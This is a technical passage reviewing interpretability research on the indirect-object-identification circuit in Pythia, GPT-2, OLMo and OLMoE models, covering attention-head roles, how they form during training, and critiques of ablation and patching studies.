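### Detecting the repeat without duplicate-token heads

GPT-2 small uses both duplicate-token and induction heads to detect the second "John". The Pythia 160M circuit uses only induction heads for this, while the circuits in the larger Pythia models also include duplicate-token heads.

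The algorithm can stay the same without duplicate-token heads, because either they or induction heads can signal which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Pythia 160M therefore carries out the same steps with one of the roles missing. Small size alone doesn't explain their absence, since GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads and uses duplicate-token heads. Tigges and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

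Pythia 160M could still contain heads that attend to earlier copies of a token but have little effect on the S-inhibition heads. The result is about what the model uses for IOI, so it provides little evidence about which attention patterns exist elsewhere in the model.

A different search might also have produced a different list. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits in one Pythia model can do the same copying task, and they obtained a similar result in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement. Their search removes connections one at a time, so when two routes can replace each other, a small difference in the inputs can determine which one remains. Path patching measures every head without eliminating routes, so its results are less likely to depend on such small differences. It can still understate a head's importance if another head takes over its function.

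### Which head is the previous-token head?

Without duplicate-token heads, the circuit depends on the induction heads to detect the repeat, and the induction heads depend on a previous-token head. Later work casts doubt on whether head 2.6 is that previous-token head.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent the 14 heads of the Pythia 160M circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write its own test prompts. Its experiments did not consistently show head 2.6 attending to the previous token. The researchers then checked 150 examples from the Pile and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

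The disagreement is more informative than agreement would have been, because an agent that repeats a published label may not have discovered anything. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the underlying model had memorised published results on at least one of their six tasks. However, a head that attends to the previous token only in some contexts could still do so reliably on IOI prompts, where this attention matters most at one word, "went".

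*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) offers another candidate, scoring heads by how much more they attend to the previous token than to other positions. Head 3.2 has by far the highest score in Pythia 160M, at about 82,000 times the baseline, and head 5.2 stands out similarly in Pythia 410M, at about 24,000 times. Head 3.2 comes before all three induction heads in the circuit, so it could supply the information they need.

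If head 3.2 does this job on IOI prompts, the role recurs and only the label on 2.6 is wrong. Path patching from both heads to the keys of the induction heads would show whether it does. The three published rounds of patching stop at the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, one step short of this test.

### Copy suppression can help or harm

Tigges and colleagues report that copy suppression heads contribute positively in Pythia, unlike in GPT-2 small. According to their explanation, both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often.

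Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy suppression head lowers a name's score by 3 times the total attention it gives to that name. If the model predicts both names equally, the head might give a third of its attention to "Mary" and a third to each of the two "Johns". This lowers "Mary" by 1 and "John" by 2, so the logit difference rises by 1. If "Mary" is already well ahead, the head might give 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and a total of 0.2 to the two "Johns". This lowers "Mary" by 2.4 and "John" by 0.6, so the logit difference falls by 1.8.

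In Pythia 160M, head 8.9 raises the logit difference and head 9.5 reduces it. Their positions in the network may explain the contrast, though Tigges and colleagues did not test this. Head 8.9 is in the same layer as the first name movers, so it cannot receive their output. Head 9.5 is one layer later, after name movers 8.2 and 8.10 have raised the logit for "Mary".

The general claim that copy suppression helps in Pythia is therefore too simple, even for the one model with a published list of heads. For the larger models, the paper does not separate the helpful copy suppression heads from the harmful ones. It refers to an appendix for the positive contribution, but that appendix defines the scores without measuring the effect.

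It is also unclear whether heads 8.9 and 9.5 deserve the label. The threshold is a CSPA score of 10%, but Tigges and colleagues' plot of these scores in Pythia 160M has an axis that ends at 0.006, or 0.6%. The plot may use a different scale, but if it doesn't, even the highest-scoring heads fall far short of the threshold.

Whatever its exact mechanism, head 8.9 resembles head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, which also helps by lowering the repeated name's score. The S-inhibition heads do not steer 8.9 and are not the main heads that steer 19.1, so both models seem to have a way of lowering that score that is partly separate from the S-inhibition heads.

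### Results for the four sizes

For the larger models, Tigges and colleagues do not list the heads, but report the share of the effect that comes from heads with known roles at each step:

| Effect on | Heads with known roles | Share of the effect in Pythia 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Name movers (including negative ones) and copy suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |
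| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Generally above 50% |

The paper plots a separate curve for each size but states only these thresholds in its text, and the word "generally" means some values may be below 50%. Even so, no size appears to use a different algorithm, although the largest model has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. All four circuits use name movers, copy suppression heads and S-inhibition heads. As with GPT-2 medium, the patching also provides evidence about connections.

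Variengien used swap graphs and also found candidates for both roles in Pythia 2.8B, which gives some independent support. However, reversing the information in the selected components never made that model prefer the wrong name. The two studies are compatible if Variengien's method missed some of the S-inhibition heads, or if the model computes part of the answer through a path that neither study identified.

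### What the unlabelled share could hide

Heads with no known role account for up to 30% of the effect on the logits and up to about half of the effect at the other two steps. These shares don't show whether many weak heads each do a little of a familiar job or a few heads do something that GPT-2 small does not do.

The unlabelled heads may also matter more than their share suggests, because the calculation adds the absolute values of the effects. Suppose that name movers raise a model's logit difference by 1.5, negative heads lower it by 0.6, and unlabelled heads raise it by 0.9. The labelled heads' share is then 2.1/3.0, or 70%. But together the heads raise the logit difference by only 1.8, and half of that comes from the unlabelled heads.

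Each share also describes only one link in the chain. If S-inhibition heads account for half of the effect on the name movers, and induction and duplicate-token heads account for half of the effect on the S-inhibition heads, the full chain of known roles could account for as little as a quarter of the effect on the name movers. The stated thresholds allow this, though both shares could be well above one half.

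The total includes only heads, so all three shares could stay high even if a larger model relied more on its MLPs to detect repeats. The automatically found circuits do include MLPs, and by design they keep at least 80% of each model's performance. However, they also include heads without known roles, so that performance does not show that the labelled heads are enough.

Ablating the labelled heads would be a more direct check. Xu found that ablating the heads with a name mover's attention pattern in Pythia 1B did not hurt performance. Tigges and colleagues do not report the three shares for that model size.

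### Limits of the comparison

Heads can qualify for these labels more easily than the names suggest. The 10% copy-score threshold for name movers may exclude few heads, since the average head in GPT-2 small scored just under 20%. Tigges and colleagues mention a further manual check of attention patterns only for the early heads. Low thresholds make high shares easier to reach, and the paper gives no figure for randomly labelled heads as a comparison. Tigges and colleagues also state in the main text that every included head lowers the logit difference when ablated, but this rule would exclude the harmful heads 9.1 and 9.5.

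Tigges and colleagues used only 70 IOI prompts, partly to fit them in GPU memory, and found that larger sets did not give noticeably better results. Seventy prompts should be enough to find heads with large average effects, but they are less suited to classifying weak heads or to checking whether the circuit works on individual sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuit's performance varied widely from sentence to sentence. Only the wrong name is repeated in all 70 prompts, so they cannot show whether the Pythia models discard every repeated name or follow a subtler rule, such as the one GPT-2 small seems to use when both names are repeated.

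Using a single family with shared training data isolates the effect of size, but the shared data could also be part of why the four models' circuits are similar, so the models are not independent tests. With only one training run per size, it is also unclear whether Pythia 160M would lack duplicate-token heads if EleutherAI trained it again. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads appeared at roughly similar points in training in versions of Pythia 14M with different random seeds. This is encouraging, but it concerns one simple kind of head in a model even smaller than the 70M one that fails at IOI.

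IOI may be too easy a task to reveal much about the effects of scale. Pythia 160M already does it about as well as models many times its size, so larger models have little pressure to learn a different method. Tigges and colleagues warn that the similarity across models might not hold for more complex tasks, which more kinds of algorithm could solve. For Pythia 6.9B and 12B, they have evidence only that the models can do IOI, which many mechanisms could explain.

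## Do the roles form in the same order during training?

In the Pythia models, heads that copy names become active before the head that does most to suppress the repeated name, and the models prefer the wrong name between these two points. Two GPT-2 training runs show a similar order. But researchers have followed only some of the circuit's roles through training, and similar timing can come from similar training conditions rather than a shared mechanism.

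### When the roles appear in Pythia

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model. Tigges and colleagues searched for a circuit at every checkpoint in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and measured how strongly its heads played certain roles. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens at every size, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads emerged over the same period, but at varying speeds and strengths. The paper does not date S-inhibition or duplicate-token heads, so the order in which all the roles form is unknown.

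The Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the larger 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of Pythia 160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently used skills first. Because the Pythia models all train on the same text, this would give them similar timetables. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context size (the length of text a model processes at once) predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. The Pythia models share both settings, which could also explain their similar timing. That timing is therefore only weak evidence of a shared IOI mechanism.

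Even within a single model, individual heads do not keep their roles throughout training, but a role can persist as other heads take it over. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to behave as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens, suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and is an induction head in the finished circuit. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance did not fall. The shares of the effect that Tigges and colleagues could attribute to known roles also stayed level, both in Pythia 160M and in the larger models, where they tested about a third of the checkpoints.

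Those shares start only once every type of head is present. The models do the task badly at earlier checkpoints, and Tigges and colleagues considered the circuits from those checkpoints generally not meaningful. Their evidence for a stable algorithm therefore doesn't cover the period when the algorithm forms.

### Pythia first learns to prefer the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied that early period in *Copying Before Suppression*, measuring how often a model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy in Pythia 160M started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. Pythia 410M reached a low of 29.3% at the same step, and Pythia 1B reached a low of 36.3% at step 1,000.

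At this point, Pythia 160M favored the wrong name only weakly, giving the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On 98.7% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name. Its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from step 1,000 to step 10,000, so the model was not getting worse in general.

The choice of prompts does not explain the result either. With new names and new sentence templates, accuracy at the low point was 34.2%. On 34 sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand with more varied grammar, it was 2.9%.

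These low points are compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that performance rarely falls once a model begins to learn a task, if "learning" means the period of improvement. The low points come before the lasting rise in performance, at about 2 to 4 billion tokens. The two findings still suggest different things about this earlier period, because a model that scores well below 50% is already using the names in the prompt, in a way that leads to the wrong answer.

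### The effect of S2 reverses

Dahiya and Blondin used activation patching to find where in the prompt this happens. They ran the model on a prompt such as the one about Mary and John, but replaced the residual stream at S2, the second "John", with its value from a prompt with "Alice" in that position. In Pythia 160M, they patched layers 3 to 5.

| Pythia 160M | Logit difference, intact | Logit difference, S2 replaced | Change |
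|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | 0.20 | +0.95 |
| End of training | 3.79 | −0.33 | −4.12 |

Disrupting S2 therefore helps the early model and badly harms the finished one. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effects (+0.92 and −4.13), so the changes come from removing the information at S2, not from adding "Alice". The effect did not change sign at the other three positions tested (S1, the IO name and the token after S1).

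This result in the finished model fits the GPT-2 small circuit, where S2 holds the evidence that "John" is a repeat, but in the early model the same position makes "John" more likely. Replacing the whole residual stream cannot show which part of the information is responsible, so Dahiya and Blondin then examined individual heads.

### The copying heads are active first

They looked for heads whose replacement improved the answer at the low point, and found 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia 410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia 1B. They then fixed each set and tested it on new names and templates, so that the heads weren't judged on the prompts used to choose them. In this test, they replaced the heads' outputs at END with their averages over prompts in which no name repeats. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in Pythia 160M, 0.29 in Pythia 410M and 0.38 in Pythia 1B.

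That result shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin kept the prompt the same and replaced only the values these heads read at S1 with values from a different name. In Pythia 160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The logits moved in the same directions at the other two sizes. The heads therefore raise the logit of whichever name they read, as expected if they copy names.

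Many other heads also attend to names, so Dahiya and Blondin compared the 21 heads with 200 control sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention patterns and outputs. The chosen set raised the logit difference by 1.09, while no control set raised it by more than 0.06 on the same prompts. In another Pythia 160M model, trained separately with more frequent checkpoints, the chosen set raised it by 0.319 and the best control set by 0.316. The evidence for one distinct group of copying heads is therefore stronger in the released model.

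Dahiya and Blondin found that, in the early model, two mentions of a name together raised its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects, which is the opposite of a special boost for repeated names. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy names from the text without regard to the task, and they can copy "John" from two places but "Mary" from only one.

Some of the copying heads in this set seem to become name movers as Pythia 160M trains. The set includes two of the four name movers in the finished circuit, 8.2 and 10.7. It also includes 4.6, which starts to count as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens, almost exactly when accuracy is lowest. At that point, 4.6 and 10.7 are among the five heads that most strongly favour the repeated name over the correct one.

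These results are compatible because a head can qualify as a name mover even while it copies "John", the wrong name. Name movers therefore appear as soon as copying does, and the steering that makes copying useful may come later. Dahiya and Blondin also found that the copying set in the released Pythia 160M eventually starts to help the model, as expected if later training directs some of these heads to the right name.

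### The suppressing head develops later

To find the most important suppressing head, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the fully trained models with its average and chose the head whose replacement hurt performance most. In Pythia 160M this was head 8.9. At END, 93% of its attention is on S2, and its output lowers the repeated name's logit. Replacing its output reduced the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, although the model still preferred the right name on 78% of prompts.

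This result supports the view of Tigges and colleagues that head 8.9 helps with IOI. The head lowers the repeated name's score directly and might also steer name movers in later layers, but replacing its whole output would not reveal this second effect.

At step 2,000, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to S2 and had almost no direct effect on the repeated name. By step 3,000, as accuracy recovered, its attention to S2 had reached 85%. Multiplying the head's output by 16 at step 2,000 still left the logit difference at −0.54, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the later one.

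Dahiya and Blondin then tested whether what this head learns is enough to improve the early model. They took its query, key, value and output weights from the end of training and put them into the same head at the low point, leaving everything else unchanged. The share of the later gain that this recovers is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{transplant}} - LD_{\text{low}}}{LD_{\text{end}} - LD_{\text{low}}},$$

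where $LD$ is the logit difference. In Pythia 160M, for example, the transplant raised it by 1.60 out of a total later gain of 4.54, or 35%.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Its attention to S2, low point → end | 0.01 → 0.93 | 0.06 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 0.53 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
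| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the later gain recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

Accuracy rose to between 69% and 89%. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered no more than 11% of the gain at any size, so the benefit depends on which heads receive mature weights. In Pythia 410M, also transplanting the eight heads that most strongly favour the correct name raised recovery from 68% to 88%.

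The transplanted head used the early model's own activations, so these already contained enough information for it to find and suppress the right target on most prompts. It is less clear what that information is. The repeated name in an IOI prompt is also the last name mentioned, so a head that suppressed the most recent name would succeed without detecting a repeat. Repetition does seem to affect head 8.9 in the finished model. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its value from a prompt without a repeat, the head's attention to S2 fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Most of that attention remained, so recency could explain part of the head's behaviour.

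### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why training produces copying before suppression. Suppressing a name may be useful only once the model has begun to predict it, or the order may come from the training data.

The second idea was tested on a toy task with sequences of three symbols. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but if the last symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one. All ten small transformers were below chance on these exceptions for a period, and in nine of them the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol reversed. So a common copying rule with a rarer exception is enough to produce the pattern, but this doesn't establish that it is the cause in Pythia.

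Two small GPT-2-style models trained on ordinary web text showed only the first half of the pattern. Disrupting S2 helped at nearly every checkpoint, and neither model developed a strong preference for the right name. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) found that a one-layer model with two heads can solve a symbolic version of IOI, with one head adding evidence for names and the other suppressing the wrong name. It did not examine which head develops first.

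### Other training runs and model families

Each released Pythia model is a single training run, so chance could have produced the early dip. Dahiya and Blondin checked this with nine 160M models from PolyPythia, a collection of retrained Pythia models. Three used different random seeds, three used the training data in a different order and three used different initial weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, with lows from 14.7% to 36.3%. Changing the second "John" to a third name improved the logit difference in every run, by 1.08 on average. This is strong evidence that the dip is a regular part of training for this model and data. Dahiya and Blondin did not identify copying or suppressing heads in these runs, so the evidence on the mechanism is weaker.

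The dip also occurs in the larger Pythia models, with lows of 29.7% at 2.8 billion parameters, 32.3% at 6.9 billion and 42.0% at 12 billion. In the two largest, disrupting S2 again helped early in training (by 0.84 and 0.43) and hurt later (by 4.12 and 3.96). Tigges and colleagues had not searched for circuits in these two models, so this is useful causal evidence that both rely on information at S2, but many different algorithms for IOI would need that information.

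Outside the Pythia family, Dahiya and Blondin examined two GPT-2 small models from the Mistral project, one of them battlestar. They compared replacing the first MLP's output with its value from a prompt without a repeat and replacing the head that suppresses the repeated name at the end of training:

| Change in logit difference | First run, step 1,500 | First run, end | Battlestar, step 1,500 | Battlestar, end |
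|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP replaced | +1.12 | −4.08 | +1.47 | −4.61 |
| Later suppressing head replaced | about 0 | −1.93 | about 0 | −1.51 |

In both runs, information related to the repeat starts to matter earlier in training than the suppressing head (10.10 in the first run and 10.7 in battlestar). This experiment did not look for copying heads, so it confirms only part of the Pythia account.

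The result for OLMo 1B is weaker. After about 4 billion tokens, its accuracy was 43.7%, and disrupting S2 raised the logit difference by only 0.04, compared with 0.95 in Pythia 160M. At the end of training, the same intervention lowered the logit difference by 5.14. The effect reverses, but the early increase is tiny, and two checkpoints cannot show the order in which heads developed.

Dahiya and Blondin caution that these models need not share one circuit, and their results on other tasks support that caution. In the greater-than task, disrupting the start year also helps early in training and harms later, although that task depends mostly on MLPs and involves no choice between names. Quite different mechanisms can therefore produce this kind of reversal. In the equivalent test on subject–verb agreement, the effect was small and positive throughout training, so the reversal does not happen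 on every task.

*Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML conference, reports nearly the same reversal in Pythia 160M (+0.94 and −4.13) and also uses nine variants of seed, data and initial weights. Dahiya and Blondin cite their own ICML workshop paper, which has a slightly different title, as a preliminary version of their study, so the abstract is almost certainly an earlier account of the same work and should not count as independent confirmation. The abstract also shows that a model has not necessarily learned to use the information a researcher can extract from its activations. During the dip, a simple classifier could tell from S2 whether a name was a repeat with 99% accuracy, but it could already do so with about 89% accuracy before any training.

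### Turnover and fine-tuning

The heads that make up simpler circuits also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In each model, of the heads that passed the test either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. Whether a former induction head still mattered depended on its new role. Three early induction heads in Pythia 1B came to attend mostly to the first token, and ablating them at the end of training did no harm. In OLMoE, head 6.1 became a duplicate-token head, and ablating it still reduced accuracy on repeated sequences by 3.1 percentage points. Induction and duplicate-token heads both detect the repeated name in IOI, so a head that made this change could remain useful there too, although Xu did not test that. Xu studied only one training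 run per model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower set of examples, mostly strengthens the roles that GPT-2 small already has. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the model on IOI sentences, and three passes through the data raised its logit difference from about 3.6 to 11.6. The new circuit included extra heads, but these had familiar roles and contributed only 2.2 of the total. Backup head 10.10 became an ordinary name mover, and even the negative name movers grew stronger. Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give the repeated name as the answer, which drove the logit difference to −11.1 after five passes. The name movers now raised the repeated name's logit, the negative name movers lowered it, and ablating the S-inhibition heads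 made almost no difference. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original roles. These results suggest that the roles are durable once they exist, but every experiment began with a model that already had the circuit, so they provide little evidence about whether a new model would develop the same one.

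## Do models trained on other data rely on the same roles?

The experimental results conflict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used path patching in *The Same But Different* and found the same roles as in GPT-2 small in a multilingual model and in a small model trained only on Chinese. Xu removed groups of heads from three models with about a billion active parameters each, found that a different group mattered most in each one, and concluded that the circuit does not carry over between model families. That conclusion depends heavily on how Xu picked the heads and scored the answers.

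### One protocol for three models

Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The Allen Institute for AI trained the last two on a web collection called DCLM, using an architecture similar to that of Meta's Llama models. OLMoE is a mixture of experts in which each MLP consists of 64 smaller networks. Only eight of these process any given token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Pythia differs from the other two in both data and architecture, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the data.

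The 500 prompts all followed one template, "When … and … went to the …, … gave a … to", with 42 names, six places and six objects. The repeated name came first in half of the prompts. Every word was a single token in all three models, so all three split the prompts the same way.

Xu used four screens to choose which heads to remove. The previous-token and induction screens measured attention on sequences of random tokens. A head passed if its attention to the relevant position was at least 100 times (previous-token) or 50 times (induction) what uniform attention would give. Eight or nine previous-token heads and three or four induction heads passed in each model. The name-mover and S-inhibition screens measured attention from END on the IOI prompts, and Xu took the top five heads from each. Xu did not screen for duplicate-token heads, negative name movers or backup heads.

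Xu then replaced each group's outputs with their averages and measured the change in accuracy, meaning how often the right name is the model's top prediction out of its whole vocabulary. For the name-mover and S-inhibition groups, Xu also removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact model | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
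| Prompts with the right name above the wrong one | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Logit difference | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| **Change in accuracy (points) without:** | | | |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random sets for comparison | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |
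| Random sets for comparison | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

On Xu's reading, Pythia relies mainly on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads, and OLMoE on name movers for its top answer.

The name movers in OLMoE and the S-inhibition heads in Pythia have about equally strong effects, at 3.4 and 3.9 standard deviations from the average for random sets of heads. Xu's specificity ratio is highest for the OLMoE name movers, at 34 times the random average, against 7.4 times for the Pythia heads. The OLMoE ratio is so large mainly because its random average is close to zero. In OLMo, the S-inhibition heads are 2.7 standard deviations from the random average, but the name-mover candidates are less than one away, so these candidates may matter no more than other heads in those layers.

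### Predicting a name and choosing between names

A model fails this accuracy test if it ranks the wrong name above the correct one, or if it ranks some other word, such as "the", above both names. Nearly all of the intact models' errors, including OLMoE's 41%, are of the second kind.

In the table, Pythia's accuracy rose by 7 points without its name-mover candidates. The intact model had scored the wrong name above the right one on only 0.2% of prompts, so almost all of the gain must come from prompts on which it had ranked a word other than the two names first. The same is true of the 26 points that OLMoE gained without its previous-token heads. Neither gain is much evidence of how the model distinguishes Mary from John.

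The logit difference does measure that choice, and on this measure OLMoE looks more like GPT-2 small. Removing its S-inhibition candidates left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference to 0.95. Xu concludes that name movers determine the top answer in OLMoE and S-inhibition heads determine its margin over the other name. These roles are close to those in the original circuit. Xu does not report the logit difference without OLMoE's name movers, so it is unclear whether the 18-point drop in accuracy came from the model answering "John" or words like "the".

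### The joint ablation in Pythia 1B

Xu also removed Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together, ten heads in all. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6%, and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had a slightly higher logit on average.

Removing the S-inhibition candidates alone lowers accuracy by 33 points, and removing the name-mover candidates alone raises it by 7. If these effects simply added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by about 26 points, but it fell by 53. Removing the name-mover candidates therefore lowers accuracy by another 20 points once the S-inhibition candidates are gone. That would be surprising if the name-mover candidates had the right attention pattern but no causal role, which is how Xu classifies them.

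Backup heads, which take over the copying when GPT-2 small loses its name movers, could explain this. They would still need a signal about which name to avoid. If Pythia 1B works the same way, it can still do fairly well after losing either its name movers or part of this signal, but not after losing both. The result of removing both would then be evidence for the original circuit.

Xu instead proposes that Pythia has two routes to the answer, an early one through the previous-token heads and a late one through the other two groups. Xu also suggests that the early heads encode the answer before the late heads read it. The joint ablation doesn't fit that suggestion well, because the model lost its preference for the right name even though the previous-token heads were left in place.

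The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Ten heads are 8% of all the heads in Pythia 1B, and Xu does not report the effect of removing ten random heads. A logit difference of −0.47 is also a weak reversal, much closer to zero than to the −3.16 that Wang and colleagues produced in GPT-2 small.

### Are the candidates in Pythia 1B really name movers?

Tigges and colleagues found name movers in Pythia 410M and 1.4B, the sizes on either side of Pythia 1B, but did not test 1B itself, so the two studies have no model in common. Tigges and colleagues also required a name mover to copy names and affect the logits directly, whereas Xu looked only at its attention.

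Attention alone cannot distinguish name movers from negative name movers, so Xu's screen could accept negative ones, such as head 9.1 in Pythia 160M, as name movers. Studies that use path patching can also disagree about such heads. Tigges and colleagues label head 9.5 in Pythia 160M a copy suppression head and report that S-inhibition heads do not steer it. Merullo and colleagues call the same head a mover and found that S-inhibition head 6.6 feeds into it.

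Xu also tested Pythia 1B on prompts such as "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in", which the model should complete with "Paris". Xu picked five heads that attend to the two cities. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. The five include 13.1, the strongest name-mover candidate on IOI, and two of the S-inhibition candidates, 8.7 and 12.1.

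Xu's explanation is that most of these heads mainly attend to the first token, and that removing them takes away a signal that competes with the task. Copy suppression would explain the results on both tasks. If these heads lower the score of whatever token they attend to, they would hurt performance on the city task, where they attend to both the right and wrong answers. On IOI, 13.1 would hurt performance because it attends to "Mary", while 8.7 and 12.1 would help because they attend to "John". Nobody has tested this, but measuring these heads' copy and negative copy scores would be a good first check that requires no new ablations.

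The S-inhibition candidates raise a similar doubt. A head can steer only heads in later layers, and in GPT-2 small every S-inhibition head comes before every name mover. In Pythia 1B, two of the five candidates are in layer 12, later than four of the five name-mover candidates. In OLMoE, three of the five are in layer 13, later than all of the name-mover candidates. These late heads could steer movers that the screen missed, or they could lower the repeated name's score directly, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Xu describes the S-inhibition heads in OLMo as lowering the repeated name's score. Either mechanism could explain a large effect from removing these heads.

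The screen may also have missed an important head. Dahiya and Blondin found that head 11.0 is the main suppressing head in Pythia 1B. It attends to S2 about as strongly as Xu's top S-inhibition candidate attends to the repeated name, but it is not among the five candidates. It may attend too strongly to the IO name to pass the ratio test, or it may behave differently on Xu's prompts.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also found, in another model, EuroLLM 1.7B, that attention is a poor guide to which heads can improve the answer. The study forced heads to attend almost entirely to chosen positions in IOI prompts. The largest gain in logit difference was more than 57%, but heads that already attended strongly to a position generally brought no gain when forced to attend there. This is weaker evidence than an ablation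 would give, because those heads' attention had less room to change.

### Why do previous-token heads matter so much in Pythia?

Removing eight previous-token heads lowers Pythia's accuracy from 90% to about 8%. If the model still predicted a name as often as before but picked between the two at random, its accuracy would be about 45%. Removing the heads must therefore do more than hide which name is repeated. Either the model usually gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, or it often predicts something other than a name. The logit difference would help to tell these apart, but Xu doesn't report it for this ablation.

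In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute to IOI through induction heads, but that route does not seem to explain the loss in Pythia. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that removing Pythia's three main induction heads reduces its ability to continue repeated random sequences by 94%. Removing the same three heads lowers IOI performance by only 1 point. The two results may not be directly comparable, because the companion paper replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, while the IOI experiment replaced them with averages. If Xu took those averages over ordinary IOI prompts, they would still indicate that a name occurs twice, and the experiment could understate the induction heads' contribution.

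Removing the previous-token heads also eliminates this ability in OLMo and nearly does so in OLMoE, where IOI accuracy nevertheless rises. These two models apparently do not need induction heads for IOI. They could detect the repeated name with duplicate-token heads instead, which would be a small variation on the original circuit and the reverse of Pythia 160M, which relies on induction heads alone. Xu's screens could not show whether they do.

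The 82-point loss is largely specific to IOI, because removing the same eight heads did not lower Pythia's score on the greater-than task and lowered it by only about 6 points on the city task. Broad damage to the model was a plausible explanation because Pythia 1B has 128 heads, compared with 256 in each of the other two models, so eight heads are a larger share of the network. The eight are also in layers 1 to 7, and many later components depend on their output. The ten random controls can't test for broad damage here, because Xu ran them only for the name-mover and S-inhibition groups. Something about IOI prompts makes these heads especially important, and path patching from them to later heads would be the natural way to find out what it is.

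### The missing check on GPT-2 small

Xu reports that GPT-2 small fails at IOI, giving the right name as its top answer on 13% of prompts and ranking it above the wrong name on 57%. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues put that figure at 99.5% and found that the right name was the top answer on 97.5%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, but that is still far above Xu's 13%.

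Xu probably tested a different model from OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The "GPT-2 124M" in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has the same architecture but was trained on FineWeb-10B, a sample of about 10 billion tokens of web text, and the study does not include OpenAI's model. If the IOI figures come from the same network, it was trained on about a thirtieth as much text as the Pythia models and may not have finished learning the task.

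The figures therefore don't show that IOI requires a billion parameters, and Pythia 160M also performs the task well. More seriously, Xu never ran the protocol on a model whose circuit is already known. Xu treats name movers as the most important group in GPT-2 small, but the protocol might not have shown this, because the negative name movers and the backups could both have obscured it. If the protocol would misdescribe the original circuit, its failure to find that circuit in other models is weak evidence that the circuit is absent.

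Xu's results support the narrower claim that an attention pattern that picks out important heads in one model may not do so in another. Xu removed groups of heads but did not trace the routes between them, so it remains untested whether Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE connect their heads as GPT-2 small does.

### Xu's other three tasks

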